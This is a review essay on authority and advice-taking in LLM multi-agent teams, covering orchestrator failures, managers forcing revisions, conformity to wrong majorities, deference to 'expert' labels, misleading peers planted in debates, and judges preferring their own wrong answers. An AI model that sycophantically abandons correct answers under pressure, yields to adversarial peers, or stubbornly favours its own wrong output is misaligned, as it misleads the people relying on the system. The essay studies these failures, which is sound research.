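A final decider's mistakes affect the whole team, however good the other members are. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an orchestrator's weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the system. If the orchestrator divides a task badly or chooses the wrong specialist, the workers are unlikely to notice, because they generally see only their own part of the task.

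Reid and colleagues also point out that a model can be excellent at hard tasks and still fail at easy ones. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent analyses a market expertly but misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The next agent trusts the number and orders materials for 105,000 units. A model with a high average score can still make a mistake like this, and the agents that receive the number may have no reason to check it.

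Żywot and colleagues recorded a case in which an orchestrator wasted its team's abilities. The question was about a line of dialogue in an online video. When the orchestrator did not reason before acting, it kept calling a video tool that did not exist until it had used up all 15 turns, even though one of its workers could have searched the web for the line. When it did reason, a single search found the line.

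If an orchestrator misreads 10% of tasks badly enough to fail them, the team can succeed on at most 90%, even with perfect workers. If three peers each misread 10% of tasks independently, a majority would misread only 2.8% of them. The benefit would be smaller if the peers tended to misread the same tasks.

Zhu and colleagues built four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers, then had people classify the systems' failures. On average, the orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures, through mistakes such as bad planning or sending work to the wrong agent, and the workers were responsible for the rest. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79%, in a system that had to retrieve and combine information from several sources, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. The orchestrator was no weaker than its workers, so the difficulty of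 the role is a more likely explanation than a poor choice of model. Zhu and colleagues add that orchestrators often had to recover from workers' errors, which makes their share of the blame look larger.

An orchestrator can also catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not rates of wrong answers. The failure rates were much closer, at 63.0% for independent agents, 53.7% for centralized teams and 53.4% for single agents. The independent agents had no way of comparing their answers, so almost any form of checking might have helped. Decentralized teams, in which peers checked one another with nobody in charge, failed 52.3% of the time.

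## What does the power to reject work do to the agents below?

An orchestrator that can send work back can correct its workers' mistakes, but it can also make a worker withdraw a correct finding. Suppose a worker finds a real flaw in a contract, the orchestrator objects, and the worker deletes the finding. A final decider that reads only the revised report never sees the finding, so a count of harmful overrides would miss this loss.

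### The authority gradient

In aviation, the difference in standing between a captain and a junior crew member is called an authority gradient. A steep gradient can stop the junior from speaking up or the senior from listening. A captain who suppressed his crew's concerns contributed to the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. In a survey of 249 airline pilots in the United Kingdom, 40% of the copilots admitted that they had kept doubts about a flight's safety from their captain several times. The concept of an authority gradient later spread to medicine through the report *To Err Is Human*, according to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*.

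*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), applies the idea to AI agents. It credits the term to Alkov et al. (1992) and describes two ways a steep gradient could cause errors. A more capable agent may overestimate what a weaker one can do and give it a task that is too hard. The weaker agent may also be reluctant to challenge a bad request, because training has made it follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them (sycophancy).

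Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out uncritically. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down. They therefore want agents to question ambiguous requests, but they argue that irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, need a steeper authority gradient than drafting an email.

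All of this is argument by analogy, and the paper does not measure how models behave under a steep gradient. Even in aviation the evidence is mixed. In US Navy and Marine Corps helicopters between 1980 and 1990, crew errors caused an estimated 2.81 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours when both pilots had the same rank, and 3.45 when they were at least two ranks apart. That difference could be chance. In two types of jet crewed by one pilot and one non-pilot officer, the rate was lowest, at 0.50, when the pilot was senior by more than one rank. The differences between the jet crews could also be chance, but they show no sign of harm from a steep gradient when the more experienced person is in charge.

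### Objections without evidence

A more direct way to study compliance is to have a superior disagree with a model without giving it new evidence. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, did this with language models playing an auditor below partner level. In one case, a manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for bills its customers might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. The model made its own estimate, and then someone told it the estimate was too high or too low.

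The models changed their estimates when the partner in charge of the audit objected, and also when a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer at another firm did. In most of the twelve model settings, they kept their estimates when the client's finance chief objected. Adding a career incentive made them revise less, and their responses described the incentive as a threat to their independence. In the classic experiment on human auditors that Wang cites, pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to approve a misstated balance, but pressure from peers had no significant effect.

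Rank alone therefore does not explain why the models gave way. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents across eight models conformed to a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time. Conformity did not consistently depend on the authority behind the norm, and an order from top executives had no clear advantage over a norm that "a few people mentioned". More capable models did not conform significantly less, although eight models are too few to rule out a difference. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) also cites an Anthropic report in which groups of agents failed to combine evidence that each held privately, and a prompt that set up a hierarchy changed little.

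None of this shows how much compliance reduces accuracy. Wang's cases had no correct estimate, so the experiment measured how far the models moved their estimates, not whether they became less accurate. But if an objection from a peer sways workers about as much as one from a boss, removing the manager's title may not make them much more willing to disagree.

### A manager that can force revisions

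In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested a more concrete form of authority, the power to send work back. At Leiden University, they had teams of LLM agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. A researcher gathered the material, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer wrote the report and a critic checked it. A manager passed the work from one role to the next.

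Each laptop went once to a hierarchical team and once to a flat one, for a total of 86 runs. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per run. In the flat team, it could only comment. Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the roles and kept the same roles for both runs on each laptop. The same five models then scored every report from 1 to 5.

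| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (1 to 5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity (1 to 5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams scored higher on utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and on clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030), where *d* is the average difference in score between the two reports on each laptop, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both gaps are small, about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. The utility gap came mainly from strategic depth, meaning how well a report connected a laptop's flaws to business consequences such as returns or lost customers. The clarity gap came from conciseness.

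Hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", or about six per report instead of four. The reports were almost equally accurate on checkable facts. Of the 86 reports, 85 gave every specification in the laptop's listing correctly, and the one mistake was in a hierarchical team's report.

### What the revisions changed

The hierarchical teams' drafts suggest that the difference arose during revision. Their first drafts contained 3.6 hedging words per 1,000, close to the 3.3 in the flat teams' reports, and were similar to those reports in length and vocabulary. In the 31 runs where the writer produced a second draft, hedging rose from 3.5 to 5.4 words per 1,000. The typical revised draft kept 88% of the earlier text and was slightly longer. Agachan and colleagues conclude that writers responded to criticism by softening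 their claims and adding qualifications, without reconsidering the analysis.

This comparison shows that the extra hedging appeared during revision. It is weaker evidence that revision made the reports worse, because the judges scored only the finished versions. Scoring the first drafts too would show whether the reports were better before the manager intervened.

Reports also tended to be less clear when managers sent work back more often. In the 11 hierarchical runs where managers never did so, clarity averaged 4.48, slightly above the flat reports on the same laptops. It averaged 4.39 after one revision request and 4.36 after two. In the three runs where the software blocked a manager's request for a third revision, it averaged only 3.79. After adjusting for the writer's model and the available reviews, each request was associated with a drop of 0.14 points, or 0.07 without those three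 runs.

The managers chose when to ask for revisions, so poor work may have led to more requests rather than the reverse. The count also includes requests to workers other than the writer. In 15 of the 17 runs with two requests, the writer produced only one new draft, and the other request usually sent that draft back to the critic. The 0.14 points are therefore not the effect of one extra rewrite.

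More hedging may even have made some reports more accurate. The critic had a tool that flagged claims with little support in the source material, and a writer should soften such claims. Agachan and colleagues did not check whether the reports' analysis was true, and they acknowledge that counting hedging words cannot distinguish justified caution from evasion. The judges may have preferred confident reports whether or not the confidence was justified.

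The design also cannot separate the effect of authority from the effect of revising. In the flat team, the run ended after the critic's review, so the writer could not respond to it. A better comparison would give that writer the same criticism as a suggestion and let it decide what to change. Wang's results suggest that a peer's criticism might cause much the same softening.

### Would a stronger manager do better?

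The Leiden experiment assigned the manager role at random, so it does not test the effect of putting the strongest model in charge. A stronger manager might send back only drafts with real problems and explain better how to fix them. It might also be more demanding and order more unnecessary revisions. Agachan and colleagues do not report results by manager model, and with only 43 laptops, such a comparison would be rough.

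The manager could reject a draft, but it did not write the report or choose between competing answers, so it did not have the final say over the content in the usual sense. The two managers' instructions also differed in more than the power to reject work. The hierarchical manager read everything the team had produced, while the flat one read only the latest output and had to follow a fixed sequence. Some of the difference in results could come from how much the manager read.

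The scores are another reason for caution. The judges agreed poorly on how good individual reports were. All five favoured the flat teams on utility on average, but GPT-5.4 leaned the other way on clarity. Many scores were also near the maximum, which left little room to detect a difference. The flat teams' reports, for example, averaged 4.997 out of 5 for how actionable their recommendations were.

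Two people also compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written them. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons, or 54%. One preferred it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19. The test was too small to confirm or refute the models' verdict, so there is still only weak evidence that people would find the flat teams' reports better.

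### Flat against hierarchical teams

Other comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams have produced conflicting results. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) tested four small models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents in flat teams answered separately, discussed the question and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave each subordinate instructions, read the responses and made the final decision, which could go against the majority.

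The flat teams scored higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. With Qwen, for example, they answered 85% of general common-sense questions correctly, compared with 75% for hierarchical teams. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. On questions about social situations, the flat teams' average lead is 9.5 points when calculated from the table of scores, but 0.9 in the statistical test. Flat teams lead in both the table and the test on general common sense and on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

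The leader's power to overrule the majority may not be the cause. Leaders also told subordinates how to approach the question, for instance by looking for counterexamples. A subordinate that follows such an instruction may give the leader a less useful answer than one that just tries to solve the problem. Muralidharan and colleagues add that flat teams may have an advantage on common-sense questions because these questions do not divide naturally into parts.

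Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *OrgAgent* that a hierarchy of agents usually did better than a flat group in which most of the same agents worked together as peers. The hierarchy copies a company's structure. Three executives plan the work, a smaller group drafts and reviews an answer, and two further agents finalise it and check its format.

| Score (out of 100) | GPT-5 mini, flat | GPT-5 mini, hierarchical | GPT-OSS-120B, flat | GPT-OSS-120B, hierarchical |
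|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (combining facts from several paragraphs) | 50.3 | 69.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 28.8 | 63.4 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 62.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 59.5 |

A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, also did better in a hierarchy on MuSiQue and SQuAD but worse on MuSR. Overall, hierarchies did better than flat teams in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens. In the Leiden experiment, the hierarchy used more tokens, probably because the flat teams there passed the work along once, while those in OrgAgent were large groups that talked for up to three rounds.

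Hierarchical teams were also better at recognising when a passage did not contain the answer. On SQuAD's unanswerable questions, they declined to answer 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and settings, while flat teams declined at most 3% of the time. This explains only part of their lead. With GPT-5 mini, the hierarchical team declined about 20 percentage points more often, but its overall score was 35 points higher.

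Some of the rest may come from how the answers are worded. The SQuAD score measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, so a correct but long-winded reply loses points. GPT-5 mini alone scored only 31, which is low for questions about a short passage and suggests wording was a problem. A stage that trims the answer to the expected form could raise the score without improving the team's judgment.

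### Does authority help when the manager can check the work?

Agachan and colleagues suggest that these conflicting results depend on whether the manager can verify the work. A manager that can find a definite mistake gives the worker something to fix, but one that can offer only an opinion may get back a more cautious version of the same text. They think hierarchy did well in OrgAgent because its short answers were easy to check, and badly in their own experiment because a business analysis has no answer key.

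An answer key alone does not explain the pattern, though. Muralidharan and colleagues found an advantage for flat teams on questions that also have short, fixed answers, and Wang and colleagues, who built OrgAgent, report that hierarchy brought smaller gains on multiple-choice tests. Researchers use the key to score the team, but the manager never sees it. The manager needs something it can check an answer against, such as a source text, a calculation or a software test.

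This version of the proposal fits the results better. On SQuAD and MuSiQue, a reviewer can look for the answer in the supplied text, whereas on a common-sense question it mostly has to rely on its own opinion. MuSR falls in between, because the story contains the clues but the reviewer has to work out what they imply. However, this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the teams differed in many other ways.

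The Leiden experiment provides no direct evidence that authority helps when a manager can verify the work. Its only checkable facts were the laptop specifications, and the flat teams got all of those right, so a manager had no errors there to correct. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents this benefit as a finding.

Even if verification helps, the manager may not need the power to reject work. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a failed check or a missing section, rather than the manager's opinion of the draft, should trigger a revision. Software can run many such checks, and a peer can report a failed one just as well as a manager can.

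An experiment could separate the effect of checking from the effect of the power to reject work by planting known mistakes in drafts, then varying whether the manager has evidence of them and whether the worker must obey. It should also include drafts without mistakes, to measure how often workers abandon correct work. If workers fix the mistakes equally well when the evidence comes as a suggestion, the benefit comes from the checking. If they ignore suggestions but obey orders, the power to reject work is useful in itself, and the designer would have to weigh that benefit against the correct work it makes them abandon.

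## Do stronger models ignore good advice?

A final decider that keeps its answer when an adviser disagrees may be rejecting bad advice or good advice. It is impossible to tell which without knowing the correct answer, and a decider that is good at rejecting bad advice can still be bad at accepting good advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from AI, uses separate rates for how often a decider follows correct advice (the hit rate) and wrong advice (the false-alarm rate). With two options and independent errors, the chance that advice changes a right answer to a wrong one is the false-alarm rate times the chance that the adviser is wrong. The chance that advice corrects a wrong answer is the hit rate times the chance that the adviser is right.

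For example, two deciders might each be right 80% of the time and have an adviser that is right 70% of the time. Both follow wrong advice 10% of the time, but the first follows correct advice 10% of the time and the second follows it 70% of the time. The first decider's accuracy would be 79.0%, slightly worse than if it ignored the adviser, and the second's would be 87.4%. An experiment that gave them only wrong advice would find no difference between them.

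### Resisting a wrong majority

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes an experiment of that kind, which provides some of the clearest evidence on model size. It tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on nine tasks, ranging from comparing line lengths to logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone. On the questions it got right, it then saw seven scripted participants give the same wrong answer without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the wrong answer.

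The average conformity rate was 13.3%. Soffer and colleagues compared model sizes on eight tasks, where the rate was 27.8% for the two smallest models, 10.4% for six medium ones and 7.1% for four large ones (at least 27 billion parameters). The small models' rate is high largely because of Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time across all nine tasks, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between size and conformity was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

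When models reasoned before answering, their average conformity rate halved to 6.7%, and its correlation with model size became significant (p = 0.003). Soffer and colleagues think size matters mainly because larger models find fewer tasks difficult. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks hardest for the other models.

Models' conformity also depended on who gave the wrong answer. They conformed 16.7% of the time when the prompt placed them in the same group as the seven participants, and 7.6% when it placed them in a different group. With the arbitrary labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green", conformity to the other group fell to 4.2%. The labels contained no information about the answer, so a model can resist a mistake simply because it discounts the source.

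That discounting can also lead models to reject a correct answer. In another condition, six members of the model's own group gave the wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one. Conformity was 21.4%, higher than when nobody disagreed with the majority. The effect largely disappeared when the models reasoned first.

When no participants had a group label, large models conformed to the wrong answer less often with each additional participant who gave the right one. Their conformity rate fell from 7.1% when none of the seven participants were right to 0.2% when five were. Small and medium models hardly improved until the right answer had almost as many supporters as the wrong one.

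These results don't show whether large models ignore correct advice. The majority was always wrong, and the experiment counted only questions that the model had already answered correctly. Every switch to the majority's answer was therefore harmful deference, and a model that ignored everyone would have scored 0%, the best possible result.

### Misled or corrected?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answer again after seeing answers from six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one.

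| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Gemma corrected just one in twenty of its mistakes when all six peers gave the right answer. An experiment that used only wrong advice would miss this and make Gemma look reliable. Qwen adopted almost any answer its peers agreed on. Neither model was good at telling right advice from wrong. They are similar in size, so size is unlikely to explain why Gemma resisted advice and Qwen followed it.

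Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Their comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the baseline for both effects already helped models correct themselves. In that baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most votes. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it see its mistake.

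Step-by-step reasoning made the models less willing to change their answers in either direction. With it, they abandoned 36.5% of their right answers, down from 63.9%, but also corrected 32.5% of their wrong ones, down from 52.7%. These figures include versions in which one peer had a title such as "team leader". Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer had a similar effect. The lower conformity that Soffer and colleagues found with reasoning may therefore come partly from models taking less advice of any kind.

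Qu and colleagues suggest that a model keeps following its earlier reasoning because the text stays in the conversation. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found a similar trade-off in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Showing the model a correct worked answer before the advice protected that answer, even when the text appeared to be someone else's, but showing it a wrong one kept correct advice from changing its answer.

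Much stronger models can be easy to sway too. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges assessed the same cases with and without a firm opinion from a supposed expert. The opinion always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. On one dataset, Claude Opus 4.7 gave up 29 of its 61 right verdicts and corrected 15 of its 21 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 74% to 57%. With that many right verdicts lost, its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected all 21 mistakes. It followed the expert more often when the expert was right (71% compared with 48%), but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

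A more tentative remark had much less effect, overturning an average of 11% of correct verdicts across four judges and five datasets. Opus therefore did respond to contrary opinions, and its main problem in this test was giving a confident one too much weight.

How much a decider should defer depends on how likely it is to answer the particular question correctly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no rule based only on the source of the advice was best for any of nine models. In one case, seeing a reference answer cut a model's accuracy from 76% to 22%.

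Models of different strengths are also hard to compare because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those tend to be on harder questions. If it accepted fewer corrections than a weaker model, the harder questions could be the reason. A fair test would give both models the same advice on questions that both got wrong with similar confidence, and on questions that both got right. The four models in Qu and colleagues' experiment are too similar in size for this comparison.

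### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model can stick to its answer in one setting and change it easily in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then showed it an answer from a fictional second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked it to answer again. Some prompts included Gemma's first answer and others hid it.

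When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if it could not see that answer and 39.2% of the time if it could. When the adviser's answer was hidden, the model never abandoned a first answer it could see. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even though this provided no new evidence.

To test whether the model gave advice the right weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with an ideal calculated from Bayes' rule, which weighs an adviser's answer by the same odds as an optimal vote. For example, if the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 90%. With two options, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. (The ideal assumes that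 the model's confidence is well calibrated and that the two make independent errors.)

When Gemma could not see its first answer, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In the example, a change that large would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers when it should not. Supportive advice changed its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

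Even when an adviser was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched to the adviser's answer more than half the time unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77%. With advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, that threshold rose to 92% and 96%, when it should have been 60% and 70%.

Gemma can both resist advice too much and overreact to it, because seeing its own answer makes it too confident, while contrary advice lowers its confidence too much. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice left it an average of 30 points less confident than the ideal. When the answer was visible, it ended up about 9 points too confident, because the boost from seeing its answer outweighed its overreaction to the advice.

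A final decider's design may therefore affect how stubborn it appears. If the model writes an answer and then reads the advice in the same conversation, it may hold on to its answer too firmly. If it receives the advice with no record of its own answer, it may accept the advice too easily. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. Because the adviser was fictional, the experiments measured how models respond to a claim about accuracy, not whether they can recognise a good argument.

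### When the final decider gives in

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a "representative agent", a model that read answers and short reasons from five peers and then gave the group's final answer. Some peers had instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the rest tried to solve the problem.

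When all five peers were honest, the models that were strongest alone gained the most from the peers' advice on science and engineering questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.8% to 53.8% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 54.1% to 58.7%, while Qwen2.5 7B did not improve. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models ignore good advice. But each model's peers were copies of itself, so the stronger models also had stronger advisers. Neither GPT-4o nor Haiku gained much on humanities questions.

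Most of the models withstood one or two misleading peers but did much worse when three of the five were misleading. GPT-4o's score on the science and engineering questions was 47.8% with two misleading peers, 41.2% with three and 19.5% with five. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, also fell on one set of questions about racial stereotypes, from 98.6% with two misleading peers to 66.8% with three.

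More capable models were better at misleading the representative, even though its prompt did not show which model had written each argument. With three misleading peers, a Qwen2.5 7B representative scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when those peers were also 7B models, and 22.6% when they were 14B models. With one misleading peer, the difference was only 1.2 points. A Qwen2.5 14B representative with one misleading peer did almost equally well whether that peer was a 7B or a 14B model.

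A more capable decider is not always harder to mislead. When a single misleading peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost about three to four points on questions about social stereotypes. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points on questions where the supplied text contained the answer, but almost nothing where it did not.

Ko and colleagues also describe cases in which one peer overturned a correct majority. In one, a 7B representative sided with a lone 14B peer against four peers who had the right answer. In another, a 14B representative accepted one long, wrong argument over several short, correct ones. These single examples show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. The instructions may also have encouraged deference, because they told the representative to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents".

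Stronger models may respond better to the quality of their advisers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and climate change after hearing from an adviser. GPT-4o did better with a stronger adviser than with a weaker one, while strong and weak advisers influenced Qwen equally. Both judges lost accuracy when the adviser persuaded them of the wrong answer. There were only two judges, and they came from different companies, so something other than strength may explain the difference between them.

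In Ko and colleagues' study, the representative always had the final say, so the results do not show how that role affects a model's use of advice. A search turned up no experiment that changes only whether the prompt gives a model the final say and measures how much advice the model takes. Without such an experiment, there is no good reason to assume that authority affects models the way feeling powerful seems to affect people.

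### Whose advice do models follow?

A correct adviser may also fail to persuade because of how the prompt describes it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers supposedly from human experts, friends or other language models. Each group was unanimous and was right half the time, whatever its label.

| Wrong answers followed, with nine supposed advisers | Human experts | Other language models |
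|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Advice attributed to friends influenced models about as much as advice attributed to other language models. The expert label made models more likely to follow correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it increased their use of advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

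Bajaj and Tiganj then had one human and one language model disagree. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the answers that models changed moved towards the human's, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% did. But the models kept most of their answers, and even with an expert they revised only about 7% on the two factual tests and 13% on moral questions.

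Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, report an apparently opposite result. GPT-4 combined two numerical forecasts after seeing how accurate each forecaster had been in the previous round. It gave a forecast labelled as human about 1.5 points less weight out of 100 than an unlabelled one. Feng and colleagues call this a bias against humans, but it is very small. When both forecasters had made large errors, the model's stated trust in them did not differ significantly by label, so asking a model whom it trusts may not show whose advice it uses.

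The two findings are compatible if models respond more to the label "expert" than to the label "human". Soffer and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since models adopted a wrong answer from other AI systems 17.4% of the time and from unspecified humans 11.8% of the time. Safety credentials also had a strong effect. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were described as safety-aligned AI systems or as having passed a safety audit, and 6.2% of the time when they were described as lacking that credential.

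The effect of job titles is less certain. Qu and colleagues gave titles such as "research director" to between one and five of the six peers. The titled peers all gave one answer, and the others gave another. As the number of titled peers grew, the models switched to their answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each additional titled peer also added a vote for that answer, so much of the increase may come from the extra votes.

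### How one agent comes to dominate a discussion

An agent can also gain influence through how it behaves in a discussion. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, studied teams of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. They ran the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini and two Qwen models, and gave the agents different roles, such as a doctor or a careless student, or different communication styles.

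Bause and colleagues model the discussion as repeated averaging, as Golub and Jackson do, except that each agent also keeps some weight on its first belief in every round. That weight measures how stubborn the agent is. An agent's influence is again the weight its first belief has in the final result.

Stubbornness can give an agent a lot of influence. Suppose one of two agents puts 50% of the weight on its first belief, the other puts 10% on its own, and each gives the rest to the other agent's current belief. The more stubborn agent ends up with 86% of the influence over their average belief, whether or not it is right.

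In the experiments, the more stubborn agents were the most influential. Confidence, especially relative to the other agents, was also one of the best predictors of influence. Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly an agent's initial probabilities favoured one answer. Agents that were more likely to be right also tended to have more influence, as they should in a well-functioning team. An agent's assigned role also affected its influence, perhaps because it made the agent sound more or less confident.

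Letting influence vary from question to question can help a team if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Bause and colleagues prove that a team outperforms its best member when the combined benefit of having different experts for different questions and averaging their beliefs is larger than the loss from giving influence to the wrong agents. If the most confident agent is often wrong, that loss can cancel the benefits. A strong model that is usually right but always confident could therefore lead the team to adopt its mistakes.

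## Do AI judges prefer their own wrong answers to better ones?

A final decider that has already answered a question often has to compare its own answer with an adviser's. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a judge's tendency to choose its own output over another model's. A decider with a strong self-preference may reject a weaker model's correct answer even after reading it in full.

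*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries of news articles, the more it preferred them. But summaries have no answer key, and a model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own.

### Tasks with known answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from good judgment using 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The prompt did not identify which model wrote each answer. Judges could declare a tie, and they saw each pair in both orders so that a habit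 of choosing the first answer would not affect the result.

The measure that matters most for a final decider covers only the cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Chen and colleagues call it the harmful self-preference propensity:

harmful self-preference propensity = cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer / all cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right

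Each case on the top line would be a harmful override if the judge were the final decider. The table shows the rate for six of the eleven judges.

| Judge | Maths | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
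| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |

Judges that were better at a task tended to choose their own wrong answers more often, although the pattern was weaker in programming and varied by model family. On maths, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers barely more often than the 3B model did, and much less often than Qwen2.5 72B.

The 86% figure for Qwen2.5 72B is an average that weights all seven opponents equally. The rate was 100% against five of them, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, which were probably the two strongest. Weak models seldom solve a problem that Qwen misses, so the 100% figures probably come from very few cases. The GPT-4o figure is a better guide for a designer, because a model like GPT-4o is worth consulting as an adviser.

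Chen and colleagues also found that better solvers were better judges. When exactly one of the two answers was right, judges' accuracy at picking it correlated with their accuracy at solving the problems themselves, at 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on general knowledge and 0.90 on programming. This correlation is partly built into the measure, because a strong solver is usually right and would score well even if it always chose its own answer. On maths, Qwen2.5 72B picked the right answer 92% of the time even though it rarely chose the other answer when its own was wrong. A high score as a judge is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise when a weaker one has corrected it.

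In the main experiment, judges had to give their verdict as a single letter, without reasoning first. Letting them reason made them less likely to choose their own wrong answers. On maths, Qwen2.5 32B chose them 71% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it, while a related model trained to reason at length did so 35% of the time. On programming, the three rates were 50%, 30% and 5%. On general knowledge, the rate never fell below 56%, and most of the improvement came from letting Qwen2.5 32B reason before its verdict. The model trained to reason also wrote its own answers, so it was judging a different set of mistakes.

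### What self-preference could cost a group

Suppose a decider is wrong on 10% of questions and its adviser is right on half of those. The adviser could then raise the group's accuracy by up to five percentage points. If the decider chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time in those cases, the group gains only 0.7 points. Even that gain disappears if the decider also switches from a right answer to a wrong one on more than about 0.8% of the questions it had right. At the 53% rate that Qwen2.5 72B showed against GPT-4o, the group would gain about 2.3 points before any such losses.

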